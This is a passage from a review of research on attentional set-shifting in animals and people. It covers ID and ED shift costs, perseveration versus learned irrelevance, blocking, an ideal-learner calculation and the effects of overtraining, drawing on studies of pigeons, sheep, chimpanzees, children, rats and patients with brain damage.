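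The 16 pigeons pecked at one of two keys, each showing coloured lines. In the first problem, the lines were red or yellow and horizontal or vertical. Colour determined which key gave access to grain for one group, and orientation did for the other. After 250 trials, all the lines became blue or green and sloped at 45 or 135 degrees. Half the birds in each group continued with the same relevant dimension, and the other half had to switch to the other dimension. The table shows how many errors they made before they chose correctly on 40 of a day's 50 trials.

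| Relevant dimension in the second problem | Errors, ID shift | Errors, ED shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 13.5 | 30.5 | 17 |
| Orientation | 54 | 67 | 13 |

Birds made more errors after an ED shift than after staying with the same dimension, whether the new problem depended on colour or orientation. The effect was statistically reliable but not large, and each average comes from only four birds. The dimension birds had to use after the shift affected errors more than the kind of shift did. Birds that changed from orientation to colour averaged 30.5 errors, compared with 54 for birds that stayed with orientation, so comparing only these two groups would wrongly suggest that pigeons find ED shifts easier. Birds that changed from colour to orientation averaged 53.5 more errors than birds that stayed with colour, but most of that difference was due to the difficulty of orientation.

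Pigeons don't always learn by dimension, however. In *Subproblem analysis of discrimination shift learning in the pigeon*, Tighe and Graf gave pigeons reversals and ED shifts in a task with two pairs of stimuli and scored each pair separately. The birds learned the pairs as independent problems, as Medin's monkeys seem to have done. The two pigeon results are compatible, because a bird can memorize particular stimuli and still pick up a weak tendency to attend to one dimension. That tendency can show when the stimuli are new, because the memorized answers no longer help.

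The difficulty of the second dimension is a problem for the only experiment with sheep. In *Executive Decision-Making in the Domestic Sheep*, Morton and Avanzo (2011) led seven sheep through a row of outdoor pens. Each pen had two objects at the end, each with a bucket beside it, and one bucket held a few food pellets. The sheep learned to choose by colour, first between blue and yellow and then, at the ID shift, between purple and green. At the ED shift, the food was next to either a cone or an upturned bucket, whatever the object's colour.

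The sheep's accuracy on the first eight choices after the ED shift fell from 82% to 45%, and the group took until the fourth day of testing to reach 80%. They needed significantly more trials to meet the criterion at the ED shift than at the ID shift. They also showed irritability when they chose wrongly, for example by interfering with the buckets.

The sheep's performance after the shift is what an attentional set for colour would produce, but two other causes could also explain it. Every sheep moved from colour to shape, so the cone and the bucket may have been harder to tell apart than purple and green. The purple and green objects also stayed in use after the shift, so a sheep that kept choosing the last rewarded colour would still have found food about half the time, which is close to the first accuracy score of 45%. To give a result as clear as the rats', the experiment would have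 needed to start half the sheep with shape and use new objects for all of them at the ED stage.

### Chimpanzees and young children

*The shifting shelf task* (Reindl, Völter and colleagues, 2023) compared chimpanzees with children on a task that needs no verbal instructions about the rule. Children looked for stickers and chimpanzees for pieces of banana, hidden under coloured cups on two sets of shelves. On one set, the reward was always under the green cup on the bottom shelf, and on the other it was always under the pink cup on the top shelf. During training, neither set included the cup that was correct on the other. In the test, both sets held the same four cups, so the correct cup from one set was a tempting wrong answer on the other.

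The experimenter switched to the other set each time the participant chose correctly three times in a row. A participant who made no errors would cause 11 switches in the 36 trials. One who chose randomly between the green and pink cups would cause about 22% of the possible switches. The table also shows the share of errors in which the participant chose the cup that was correct on the other set. If errors were random, this share would be one-third.

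| Group | Possible switches made | Errors that chose the other set's cup |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 52% | 68% |
| Children aged 3 | 50% | 73% |
| Children aged 4 | 59% | 77% |
| Children aged 5 | 80% | 87% |

The 50 chimpanzees that reached the test switched about as often as the three- and four-year-olds and less often than the five-year-olds. The oldest group had only 13 children, including one aged six, so its average is less certain. The children also had an extra training session before the test because weekends and absences often separated their testing days.

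The five-year-olds made the fewest errors, but a larger share of their errors came from applying the rule for the other set. Reindl and colleagues suggest that older children attend to the relevant cup in an almost all-or-none way, so they usually attend to the right one, and when they fail, they choose the only other cup that has mattered. The chimpanzees' errors were more scattered, which could mean that the chimpanzees formed weaker sets, or that they were less attentive or less careful.

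The shelf task mainly measures how well someone switches between two rules they already know, not a shift cost in the sense used for rats. The participants never meet new exemplars, so the result can't show whether they would carry a preference for a dimension over to new cups. They could also learn a separate answer for each set of shelves, much as people in the experiment with red and green screens could tell from the setting which word to use. The use of familiar rules may be why performance improved with age here but not in the tray task with new cups and fillings.

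### When there is no cost

A learner can perform better after a change of rule without being more flexible. Reindl and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees and baboons were more likely than human adults to abandon a learned rule when a shortcut became available. The researchers suggested that the animals had been less likely to form a set in the first place, and did not conclude that they were more flexible.

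The same reasoning applies to a shift cost of zero. An animal that never formed a set searches both dimensions each time, so it can show no shift cost without having shifted its attention. Slow learning at the ID stage is the warning sign, as in the earlier example of a rat that took 15 trials at each stage.

Several studies have found that extradimensional (ED) shifts are no harder than intradimensional (ID) shifts. Goldfish and carp that had learned a problem with red and yellow lines did about equally well on a second problem with blue and green diagonals, whether or not the relevant dimension changed. Baxter and Gaffan note that rats have even found ED shifts easier than ID shifts in spatial learning. These results don't prove that fish never form attentional sets, or that rats can't form them for places, because an effect can be absent when the animals had too little training, the dimensions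 were hard to separate or the reward was unsuitable.

The evidence from adolescent mice is less clear. In *Automatic Intra-/Extra-Dimensional Attentional Set-Shifting Task in Adolescent Mice*, Ciampoli, Scheggia and Papaleo (2021) used an automated apparatus in which a mouse pokes its nose into one of two holes, marked by lights and odours. Adult mice needed more trials for the ED shift than for either of the two preceding ID shifts. Adolescent mice needed more trials for the ED shift than for some of the earliest stages, which Ciampoli and colleagues take as a sign that the adolescents had formed a set. But they report no significant difference between the ED shift and the ID shifts, which is the comparison that matters. Only 8 of the 13 normal adolescents finished the task, so the experiment may have been too small to find a difference. Ciampoli and colleagues make a similar criticism of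 earlier digging experiments with adolescent rodents, in which even the adults did not perform as if they had formed a set.

An animal may show no cost of shifting because it never formed a set. In a 2017 experiment by Tait and colleagues, rats with damage around the subthalamic nucleus needed an average of 4.3 fewer trials at the ED stage than at the ID stage. That difference alone could be mistaken for flexibility, but these rats took 5.6 more trials than the controls at the ID stage and did not differ reliably from them at the ED stage. They had not benefited from their earlier experience with the relevant dimension, so the researchers found no evidence that they had formed a set.

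In the second example, an earlier experiment had found no apparent difference between ID and ED in rats with damage to the orbital prefrontal cortex. Tait and colleagues describe a later experiment that gave such rats four ID problems in a row before the ED shift. The rats gradually improved over the four problems and were then slower at the ED shift, which was the cost missing from the earlier experiment. They could form a set, but needed more problems to do it. The improvement alone could have meant that the rats were getting better at learning problems of this kind, but then they should have done well at the ED problem too.

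Rats can also show no extra difficulty in shifting between dimensions if they can smell the cereal through the digging material, because they then don't need to attend to either dimension. Reversals provide a check, since a rat that follows the intended cues should begin each one with an error. Control rats made no errors in only five of 1,422 reversals. If errorless reversals occur more than once or twice in a group of 6 to 12 rats, Tait and colleagues recommend checking whether the rats are using the scent of the food.

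### How scoring can hide the cost

Sometimes animals do learn more slowly when the relevant dimension changes, but the scores don't show it. This is usually because the trial count leaves out the first four trials of each stage. These are exploratory trials, on which the rat may try both bowls, and it can already learn the answer during them.

Suppose a rat makes one error at the ID stage and chooses correctly from the second trial on. It completes a run of six correct choices on trial 7. At the ED stage, it makes four errors before the run and finishes on trial 10. Counting every trial gives a shift cost of three. If the run can begin only after the four exploratory trials, and those trials are not counted, the rat scores six at both stages, so the same behavior gives a shift cost of zero.

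If researchers did not count the exploratory trials, the 64% of rats in the pooled data that made no errors after the fourth trial of the ID stage would all receive the minimum score of six. The measure could no longer distinguish a rat that knew the answer by the second trial from one that knew it by the fifth. Tait and colleagues therefore advise counting the exploratory trials.

The criterion can also distort the result, mostly when learning is very slow. A rat that only guessed would make six correct choices in a row after 126 trials on average. If a treatment prevents rats from learning the ED problem at all, some will pass by luck, and their scores will make the problem look difficult rather than impossible. A criterion of eight correct choices out of ten, which the experiment with adolescent mice used, is easier to meet by guessing. The chance of meeting it within the first 20 trials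 is about 20%, compared with 12% for six in a row. A limit on the number of trials prevents endless guessing, but it creates a different bias if the experimenter excludes the animals that reach it. The averages then describe only the animals that shifted, and may leave out those with the strongest sets.

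## Clinging to the old dimension or ignoring the new one

At an ED shift, a learner has to stop responding to the dimension that used to matter and start learning about one that used to predict nothing. Difficulty stopping is called *perseveration*, and difficulty learning about the newly relevant dimension is called *learned irrelevance*. A rat that has to move from odour to digging material may be slow because it keeps comparing scents. Or it may have stopped comparing scents but be slow to learn about the material, because the material made no difference for many trials. Both problems can slow the shift by the same amount.

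Errors alone don't show why a learner fails to shift. A monkey that keeps choosing by colour on conflict trials may be unable to stop using colour, or it may not have noticed that form now matters and have nothing better to go on. Reversal researchers often count early errors as perseveration and late errors as slow learning of the new answer. Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015), in *The rat's not for turning*, object that both old stimuli are present on every trial, so a habit of choosing the previously rewarded one and a habit of avoiding the unrewarded one can each affect both early and late errors. The same objection applies to an ED shift that keeps both old dimensions.

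Nilsson and colleagues also distinguish learned irrelevance from *learned non-reward*. Ginger never marked the food in the rat's first compound problem, so slowness to choose ginger after the reversal would be learned non-reward. Coarse tea held the food half the time, so if the tea's coarseness later came to predict where the food was, slowness to use it would be learned irrelevance.

### Replacing one dimension at a time

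An experimenter can separate the two causes by replacing one of the old dimensions with a new one at the shift. Suppose people have learned to choose between displays such as two red bars and three blue bars. The correct answer depends on colour, and number is irrelevant. The table shows three ways to continue the experiment.

| Change at the shift | Example of a choice | Correct answer | What could slow the learner |
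|---|---|---|---|
| Keep colour and number | Four yellow bars or five pink bars | Four, in either colour | Perseveration, learned irrelevance or both |
| Replace number with size | One large yellow bar or one small pink bar | Large, in either colour | Perseveration |
| Replace colour with size | Four large bars or five small bars, all white | Four, in either size | Learned irrelevance |

In the second row, people have had no chance to learn that size is irrelevant, but they can still choose by colour. In the third row, colour no longer distinguishes the displays, so people can't choose by it, but they may have learned to ignore number.

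*Contrasting mechanisms of impaired attentional set-shifting in patients with frontal lobe damage* (Owen, Roberts and colleagues, 1993) used this design to compare two groups of patients who do badly on ordinary shift tests. In 1991, Owen and other colleagues had found that patients with frontal-lobe damage, but not those with temporal-lobe damage, had particular trouble with ED shifts. People with Parkinson's disease also had trouble with them, but those who failed tended to describe elaborate, mistaken strategies, which didn't sound as if they were stuck on the old dimension.

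The 1993 experiment included 25 healthy controls, 18 people who had undergone frontal-lobe surgery, half of them for epilepsy, and 49 people with Parkinson's disease. Of the Parkinson's patients, 26 had not yet taken any medication and 23 were taking L-dopa, which the body converts into dopamine, a chemical messenger that the disease depletes. Everyone completed both substitution tests, which used different dimensions, so nobody had to shift to or from the same dimension twice. Each test had an ID shift and then an ED shift, each with new exemplars and followed by a reversal. The criterion and the 50-trial limit were the same as in the CANTAB task.

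Owen and colleagues added up the errors at each shift and at the reversal that followed it. The table shows how each group compared with the controls at the ED stages.

| Group | Perseveration test | Learned-irrelevance test |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal-lobe surgery | More errors | No reliable difference |
| Parkinson's disease, no medication | More errors | More errors |
| Parkinson's disease, L-dopa | No reliable difference | More errors |

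The frontal patients averaged 13.6 errors on the perseveration test and 3.4 on the learned-irrelevance test. No group differed reliably from the controls at the ID stages, whose scores also included a reversal, so a general difficulty with reversals probably doesn't explain the frontal patients' errors. Age probably doesn't explain them either, since these patients were on average about 19 years younger than the controls.

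The controls also made slightly more than twice as many errors on the perseveration test as on the other one. The previously relevant dimension seems to have been the bigger obstacle for healthy adults too.

The frontal result is much stronger than the others. The test statistics for the three Parkinson's differences imply p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Owen and colleagues planned six comparisons in advance and did not correct for multiple testing. With a strict correction, only the frontal difference would remain significant.

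They suggest that L-dopa protects patients from perseveration. The medicated patients generally had more advanced disease, so a milder illness can't explain why they perseverated less. However, the two groups were different people, and doctors had decided who needed the drug. Testing the same patients on and off the drug would give better evidence.

### Is the split real?

The substitution design has its own weakness because the replacement dimension is new. Fijałkiewicz, Batko and Gruszka (2023), in *Learned Irrelevance, Perseveration, and Cognitive Aging*, note that some researchers think responses to novelty could even account for learned irrelevance. The new dimension is correct on the perseveration test and wrong on the learned-irrelevance test, so a person drawn to anything new would do well on the first and badly on the second, like the patients on L-dopa. A person who avoids new things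 would show the reverse pattern, like the frontal patients. The difference between these two groups could then reflect their reactions to novelty, although this doesn't so easily explain the unmedicated patients, who did badly on both tests.

Gauntlet-Gilbert, Roberts and Brown (1999), in *Mechanisms underlying attentional set-shifting in Parkinson's disease*, tested a stricter prediction of the learned-irrelevance account. If patients are unusually good at ignoring a formerly irrelevant dimension, they should do worse than controls when they need that dimension but better when ignoring it helps. For example, they should be less distracted by number if number stays irrelevant and size becomes relevant.

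The medicated patients made more errors on both kinds of shift and failed to show the corresponding pattern for perseveration. They had trouble whenever the relevant dimension changed, but not when it stayed the same. Gauntlet-Gilbert and colleagues conclude that attention in Parkinson's disease is too rigid in general, with no sign of extra learned irrelevance. However, the patients also made more errors after they had learned a rule, which rigid attention doesn't obviously explain.

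This is strong evidence against the 1993 interpretation, because far fewer causes could explain a deficit on one test combined with an advantage on another than could explain a deficit alone. But Słabosz and colleagues tested in 2006 whether dopamine affects learned irrelevance in Parkinson's disease, and later researchers cite their data alongside the 1993 results as support for the idea that patients have more learned irrelevance. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the patients' difficulty.

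The same 2006 study included healthy younger and older people, and found no reliable difference in learned irrelevance between them. Fijałkiewicz and colleagues followed this up with 60 healthy adults aged 40 and over. On each trial, two letters or two numbers appeared in different colours, and people had to classify the one in the target colour, for example as a vowel or a consonant. After 40 trials, an instruction changed the target colour. If people had been responding to blue and ignoring red, there were two possible changes:

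- In the perseveration condition, they responded to yellow and ignored blue.
- In the learned-irrelevance condition, they responded to red and ignored yellow.

The correlation between age and slowing after the change was 0.259 in the perseveration condition (p = 0.046) and 0.226 in the learned-irrelevance condition (p = 0.083). These correlations are almost the same, although only the first is significant at the usual threshold. With 60 people, their 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.01 to 0.48 and from about −0.03 to 0.45. Fijałkiewicz and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results as support for the view that learned irrelevance doesn't depend on age. The correlations between age and accuracy differed more, at −0.287 for perseveration and −0.108 for learned irrelevance, but a gap of that size could also easily arise by chance in a sample this small.

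The task also differs from an ED shift because all the targets are colours, so the relevant dimension never changes, and because people are told which colour to look for. It measures how quickly someone can follow a new instruction while an old target or an old distractor is on the screen. This is related to set shifting, but a person who switches quickly when told to may still be slow to discover a new rule.

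### Evidence from the brains of animals

The patients varied in their injuries, illnesses and medication, but in animals, experimenters can choose which part of the brain to disrupt and compare the result with untreated animals. Birrell and Brown's rats with medial frontal damage had trouble only with the ED shift. They learned the first problem, the ID shift and the reversals normally. Similarly, monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex form an attentional set normally but have trouble with the ED shift.

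These results show that learning by dimension and changing dimension are at least partly separate abilities. They don't show whether the animals perseverated or ignored the newly relevant dimension, because both original dimensions were still present after the shift. The human results make perseveration more likely, but confirming it would require a substitution test with the same lesions.

Another kind of disruption has nearly the opposite effect. In *Chemogenetics Reveal an Anterior Cingulate–Thalamic Pathway for Attending to Task-Relevant Information* (2020), Bubb, Aggleton and colleagues inhibited cells in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain. They used a virus to make the cells produce an artificial receptor, then gave the rats a drug that inhibits cells by activating that receptor. Control rats received the same drug and a virus without the receptor.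 Both groups did the digging task with four ID problems in a row, followed by an ED shift and a reversal.

The 11 treated rats learned the four ID problems more slowly than the nine controls, but learned the ED shift faster. The controls needed more trials for the shift than for the fourth ID problem, as usual, while the treated rats needed fewer. The reversal was equally hard for both groups, and they took equally long over each trial, so the treated rats weren't just generally slower or less motivated.

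About two weeks later, the rats learned two problems based on the dimension that had been relevant at the end of the first test. Then, for the first time, they had to use location to find the food, which might always be in the left chamber, for example. The controls again had a shift cost. The treated rats had neither a cost nor a benefit, although this time they had learned the preceding ID problem as quickly as the controls.

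The simplest explanation, that treated rats had formed a weaker set and so had less to abandon, would account for a missing shift cost but not for the first ED shift being easier than the ID problems. A rat that attends equally to odour and material should find both kinds of problem equally hard. Bubb and colleagues propose that the cingulate normally helps a rat attend to cues that have reliably predicted food, and that without it, unreliable cues attract more attention than they should. In their view, this system competes with a medial prefrontal system that promotes switching. Damage to the prefrontal system makes a rat slow to change dimension, while damage to the cingulate system makes it slow to settle on one.

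A second experiment disrupted only the connection from the cingulate to the anterior thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. The nine treated rats were slower than the seven controls on the first two ID problems but not on the last two. They then learned the ED problem about as quickly as the fourth ID problem, while the controls took longer over it. Bubb and colleagues report a shift benefit here too, but they compared the ED problem with the average of all four ID problems, including the two on which the treated rats were slow.

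It isn't certain what the treatment did to the cells. In the first experiment, a chemical marker of nerve-cell activity rose in the cingulate and some connected regions, although the receptor should have reduced activity. Bubb and colleagues therefore prefer to say that the treatment disrupted the region rather than silenced it. The uncertainty limits what the experiment can show about the circuit, but it doesn't change the behavioural result.

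The treated rats were more flexible at the ED shift because they had a weaker attentional set. The rats with subthalamic damage described earlier also seem to have had a weak set, but they were no faster than their controls at the ED stage.

Studies of marmosets also suggest that abandoning a dimension is different from abandoning a particular choice. As Owen and colleagues describe, depriving the prefrontal cortex of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, made reversals harder but had no effect on ED shifts. Depriving it of dopamine made ED shifts easier but had no effect on reversals. The easier ED shifts could be another case of a weaker set. They also complicate the simple idea that more dopamine makes attention more flexible.

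### Blocking

A learner can also neglect a useful cue that has never been irrelevant. In *blocking*, a person or animal first learns that one cue predicts an outcome. A second cue then appears alongside the first, and the same outcome follows. The learner picks up little about the second cue, even though the outcome always follows it.

Suppose a patient gets a fever after eating apples. Later, the patient gets a fever after eating apples and bananas together, and a rash after eating carrots and grapes together. Bananas have accompanied the fever as often as grapes have accompanied the rash. But Kruschke reports that when people in experiments of this form are asked what will follow a meal of bananas and grapes, they strongly prefer the answer corresponding to a rash. They have learned about the grapes and largely disregarded the bananas.

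There are two main explanations. The first is that people learn only when something surprises them. The apples already predict the fever, so the fever is no surprise when bananas are added, and people learn nothing about the bananas. The second is that the learner pays less attention to the added cue, an idea that *Blocking and Associability Change* (Jones and Haselgrove, 2013) attributes to several theories. Both explanations can be true, but they make different predictions about what happens when the added cue later becomes useful. A learner that has merely learned nothing about bananas should then learn about them at the normal speed, while one that has learned to ignore them should be slow.

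People do seem to be slow to learn about a blocked cue. Le Pelley, Beesley and Suret tested this in 2007 by pairing a blocked cue with one that had not been blocked, then following the pair with a new outcome. The outcome was equally surprising for both cues, but people learned more about the one that had not been blocked. Kruschke cites several experiments with the same result. People who show stronger blocking also show larger differences in how long they look at each cue in the final test, which fits the attention account. However, a very noticeable added cue is hard to block, and it can even take over some of the influence of the cue that people learned about first.

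The optional shift with cartoon snakes resembles blocking, because skin and tail both predicted poison and people learned more about one than the other. But all the skins and tails in that task were new, so none could already predict the answer, and people could carry over only their attention to a dimension. In blocking, they carry over knowledge of a particular cue, which is why both explanations are possible.

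Blocking also differs from learned irrelevance in that the neglected cue does predict the outcome, but is redundant with a cue the learner already uses. If correct answers usually win comparisons and are also usually longer, a preference model that has learned to score by length may neglect correctness because it is redundant, even though the comparisons gave no evidence that it is useless.

Animals respond more strongly to redundant, or blocked, cues than to uninformative ones. *The fate of redundant cues during blocking and a simple discrimination* (Pearce, Dopson and colleagues, 2012) reports this result in animals trained with both kinds of cue. In a 2013 experiment, people similarly judged a blocked food to be a more likely cause of stomach ache than an uninformative food. These findings are a problem for the idea that blocking occurs only because the outcome is no longer surprising,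 since the best-known theory of that kind predicts the opposite order.

In *A test for a difference in the associability of blocked and uninformative cues*, Uengoer, Dwyer and colleagues (2019) asked whether people would also learn something new about blocked cues more quickly. Sixty students predicted a patient's allergic reactions to different foods. The first stage included meals like these, in random order.

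| Meal | Reaction | What the second food adds |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | Fever | |
| Apples and bananas | Fever | Bananas are redundant |
| Carrots and lemon | Fever | Lemon is uninformative |
| Grapes and lemon | Rash | Lemon is uninformative |

In the second stage, every meal combined one blocked food with one uninformative food, and the patient had one of two new reactions. The blocked food determined which reaction occurred for half the students, and the uninformative food did for the other half. If blocked cues kept more of people's attention than uninformative ones, the first group should have learned faster, but both groups improved at the same rate over 24 trials.

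Two further experiments also found no difference. Null results are weak evidence by themselves, but the method can detect a change in attention, because earlier training did affect later learning in another experiment in the series, which compared blocked cues with previously informative ones. People seem to know more about a blocked cue than about an uninformative one, yet to be about equally slow to learn something new about either.

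This comparison may not apply to every case of blocking. Uengoer and colleagues mixed meals of apples alone with meals of apples and bananas from the beginning, while in the 2007 experiment people learned about the first cue before the second appeared. A cue that appears when the learner can already predict the outcome could lose more attention than one that was there from the start.

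## What makes a learner let go

How long a learner keeps using an old dimension depends partly on the circumstances of the change. Experimenters have varied how much training comes first, how reliable the feedback is, how often the rule has changed before, whether anything visible marks the change, and what people know about it in advance. A simple calculation shows how much some of these factors should matter to a learner that makes full use of its evidence.

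### An ideal learner

Suppose a learner is weighing two hypotheses, that colour decides the answer and that shape does. It already knows which colour and which shape to look for. When both are on the same object, the feedback favours neither hypothesis, so the learner gets evidence only from conflict trials, where they are on different objects. Let *p* be the probability that feedback on a conflict trial supports the dimension that decides the answer. Each conflict trial then multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*) in favour of the dimension the feedback supported.

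After a change from colour to shape, shape is right on a proportion *p* of conflict trials and colour on the rest. The log-odds for colour therefore fall by an average of (2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) per conflict trial. If a fraction *c* of all trials are conflict trials, and the log-odds for colour start at *L*, the expected number of trials until the two hypotheses are equally likely is about

*L* / [*c*(2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]

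The table is a hypothetical example. It assumes the learner starts out 1,000 to 1 in favour of colour, so *L* is about 6.9.

| Reliability of feedback (*p*) | Trials needed if half are conflict trials | Trials needed if 1 in 20 is a conflict trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 166 |
| 0.7 | 41 | 408 |

The true averages are somewhat higher because evidence arrives in whole steps. At *p* = 0.9, shape has to be right four more times than colour before the odds reach or pass even. That takes five conflict trials on average, which means 10 trials in all if half are conflict trials and 100 if one in 20 are.

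The learner in the right-hand column changes more slowly than the one in the middle column because it sees a tenth as much relevant evidence, not because its attention is more rigid. Slow change is therefore weak evidence of rigid attention unless one knows how often the two dimensions disagreed.

The starting odds depend on what the learner believes about change. If it thinks rules never change, every conflict trial on which colour is correct adds to *L*, so longer training delays the shift. A learner that expects changes can only become so confident. If it thinks the rule switches between colour and shape on one trial in 20, its odds that colour still matters can never exceed 19 to 1 at the start of a trial. From those odds, with *p* = 0.9 and conflict on half the trials, the formula gives about 3 trials instead of 8.

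*Doubting what you already know* (2020) describes a fuller version of this learner. In its task, only one of three arrows matters at a time, and the relevant arrow changes without notice. The learner tracks the probability that each arrow is relevant. It also estimates how long ago the last change happened, because earlier observations no longer help.

### What people do instead

People seem to use shortcuts to work out which dimension is relevant. In the task in Wilson and Niv's *Inferring Relevance in a Changing World* (2012), one dimension determined reward at any moment, and the relevant dimension could change without warning. A model that attended selectively and tested one hypothesis at a time described people's choices better than ideal probabilistic inference did. Wilson and Niv suggest that working out what is relevant is usually too demanding for the brain to do optimally, so it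 relies on shortcuts even in tasks simple enough to do without them.

The difference matters most just after a change. The ideal learner gains confidence in shape from the same trials that lower its confidence in colour. Someone testing only colour may notice that it has started to fail without noticing that shape would have succeeded, and then has to begin a new search, which is slow if there are many other hypotheses to try.

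In *Modeling the Evolution of Beliefs Using an Attentional Focus Mechanism*, Marković, Gläscher and colleagues (2015) used bets to measure people's beliefs, because choices reveal beliefs only indirectly. Twenty-two trained volunteers saw pairs of cards that differed in colour, shape and direction of motion. A computer program picked the card with, say, the red object, but sometimes deliberately picked the wrong one. The volunteers then divided $20 among the three dimensions according to how likely they thought each was to be the relevant one. The models that best explained the bets included a mechanism that concentrated attention on some dimensions at the expense of others.

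Volunteers bet less on the correct dimension in blocks where it could change. This is a poor measure of their inflexibility, because the program also made more errors in those blocks, 30% compared with 20%. Any two features from different dimensions, such as red and circular, were on different cards half the time. With *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.5, even the ideal learner would shift its odds between two such features by a factor of only about four in eight trials, the minimum time between changes.

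*Humans combine value learning and hypothesis testing strategically* (2022) suggests that people don't always test one idea at a time. Participants built their own stimuli and tried to discover which features earned rewards, when one, two or three dimensions could matter. The best model combined serial hypothesis testing with gradual learning about all features in parallel, and people changed the balance between the two as the task became more complex. Parallel learning is more accurate in the long run but requires keeping track of more information.

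### More training before the change

Extra training can make a reversal easier to learn. In 1953, Reid trained rats to choose between black and white in a Y-shaped maze. Some rats had a reversal as soon as they met the criterion, and others first had 50 or 150 additional trials. The group with the most training learned the reversal fastest. For a learner that never expects change, extra training should instead make it harder to abandon what it has learned.

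In a review of this literature, *Effects of Initial Discrimination Training on Subsequent Shift Learning*, Sweller (1972) points out that those rats kept choosing the old colour for longer than the other groups, but spent less time repeatedly choosing the left or right side whatever its colour. Extra training may have taught them that brightness was what mattered, which still helped after the answer reversed. The ideal learner in the calculation cannot gain this benefit because it already knows the candidate dimensions.

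Experimenters regularly replicated Reid's result until about 1961, but often failed to after that. Most experiments in which rats learned a location found no benefit from extra training, and some found that it slowed the reversal. Experiments with visual tasks found the benefit more often, but about half of those from the late 1960s did not. Peter Eimas, for example, found no reliable effect in 1967 with either brightness or form. Sweller agrees with Mackintosh that the benefit requires a difficult problem and a large reward, at least with the usual criteria for learning. But in one of Sweller's experiments, rats showed the benefit on an easy spatial problem when the less-trained group reversed after meeting only a low criterion. The same number of extra trials can therefore have different effects in different tasks, since a rat may already know an easy problem thoroughly when it reaches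 the standard criterion.

Sweller compares three rat studies of how overtraining affects shifts to another dimension. Komaki found that overtraining helped, Mackintosh found that it hindered, and Tighe, Brown and Youngs found no effect. Only in the last study was the second dimension present but irrelevant during the first problem. In the other two, the rats had no chance to learn to ignore it, so the results concern only their tendency to keep attending to the old dimension. Komaki and Mackintosh still got opposite results, even though their studies were alike in this respect.

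The evidence from people is only slightly clearer. Grant and Berg (1948) studied this question with card sorting in *A behavioral analysis of degree of reinforcement and ease of shifting*. In *The effects of overtraining on a reversal and nonreversal shift*, Hochman (1966) gave children aged 12 and 13 a modified card-sorting test. Reversals were easier than shifts to another dimension, but the amount of earlier training had no significant effect.

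Sugimura and Hirose, in *Effects of overtraining on conditional discrimination shifts*, did find an effect of overtraining in college students. In their task, a cue indicated which of two dimensions to use. Students who stopped training after eight correct choices in a row showed no significant difference between ID and ED shifts. Overtrained students learned the ID shift significantly faster than the ED shift. Sugimura and Hirose suggest that students first connect the cue with particular stimuli and only later with a whole dimension. The earlier evidence on reversals showed that overtraining also makes preschoolers shift more like adults.

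Overtraining can increase the difference between staying with a dimension and leaving it, but it doesn't always make leaving slower. If a learner has barely mastered the first problem, more practice may strengthen its attachment to the old dimension, which would slow an extradimensional (ED) shift, but also improve its general grasp of the task, which would speed the shift up.

### Unreliable feedback

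Rewarding only some correct choices gives a learner less reason to be confident, but it also makes a missing reward less surprising. In a 1963 experiment that Sweller describes, Erlebacher trained rats on a brightness problem and rewarded correct choices either every time or half the time. Overtraining had no effect on the later reversal in rats rewarded every time, but slowed it in rats rewarded half the time. One explanation is that rats used to getting no food after some correct choices don't take its absence as a sign that something has changed. The experiment used a reversal, so it doesn't show that the same would happen with a change of dimension.

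The reliability of one cue also affects how readily people learn about others. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* (2020) compares non-predictive cues that appeared with a predictive cue to non-predictive cues that did not. People later learned new associations less readily for the first kind. A dimension may therefore be harder to learn about if it was useless while another was reliable than if the whole situation was uncertain. However, an earlier and more complex experiment by Livesey and colleagues found no difference between the two kinds of cue.

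### Practice with earlier changes

A learner that has been through many changes should expect another. In 1949, Harry Harlow called the improvement that comes with such practice *learning set*. Monkeys at first guess on the second trial of a new two-choice problem, but after a few hundred problems they get that trial wrong 10% of the time or less. Tait and colleagues use the term for the way animals learn reversals faster as they experience more of them. They regard learning set as an addition to ordinary learning, which would explain why an animal can learn a single reversal well without it.

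One earlier extradimensional (ED) shift is apparently not enough to make the next one easier. The 99 rats that took the seven-stage test twice showed as clear a shift cost the second time. But the relevant dimension changes only once in that test, so the rats got more practice at sticking with a dimension than at switching to a new one.

How well people learn each problem before it changes also seems to matter. Sweller gave people a series of shifts to new dimensions, with similar solutions each time. People who had to meet a high criterion on each problem learned every new one faster than the last, while those who moved on after meeting a low criterion eventually couldn't solve the problems. So frequent change doesn't produce flexibility if each rule disappears before the learner has understood it. Because the solutions were similar, the high-criterion group may also have learned what kind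 of answer to look for, which would help less with an unfamiliar kind of rule.

More recently, *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* (2025) examined what rats attend to as rules change. Its task used visual and auditory cues, but the rat's previous location and its outcome could also matter. The researchers inferred each rat's attention from its head movements and current strategy, then built this into learning models in which a single feature could dominate both choice and learning. As in Wilson and Niv's account of people, following one feature at a time makes a complicated problem manageable for such a learner. A rat can also become more flexible by getting better at shifting its narrow focus, without attending to everything at once.

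### Changes the learner can see

In some experiments on flexibility, a cue signals which task to do on each trial. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* (Klanker, Feenstra and Denys, 2013) distinguishes this *task switching* from set shifting, in which the learner has to infer the new rule from feedback. New stimuli are an intermediate case, because the learner can see that something has changed but not which dimension now matters.

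Livingston, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for the phosphodiesterase type-4 inhibitor, roflumilast*, compared the two situations in 18 healthy volunteers aged 45 to 70. Each screen showed two pictures, each made of a face overlaid on a building. One of the two faces or two buildings was the target, and the volunteers had to choose the picture that contained it. They then chose again with each face paired with the other building, and received feedback after this second choice. After six correct responses in a row, either new pictures appeared or the old ones stayed and the target changed. Both kinds of change could require either an ID shift, such as from one building to another, or an ED shift.

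The volunteers made more errors when the target changed but the pictures stayed the same than when both changed (F = 13.70, p < 0.001). They also made more errors after ED shifts than after ID shifts, though this effect was statistically weaker (F = 6.43, p = 0.014).

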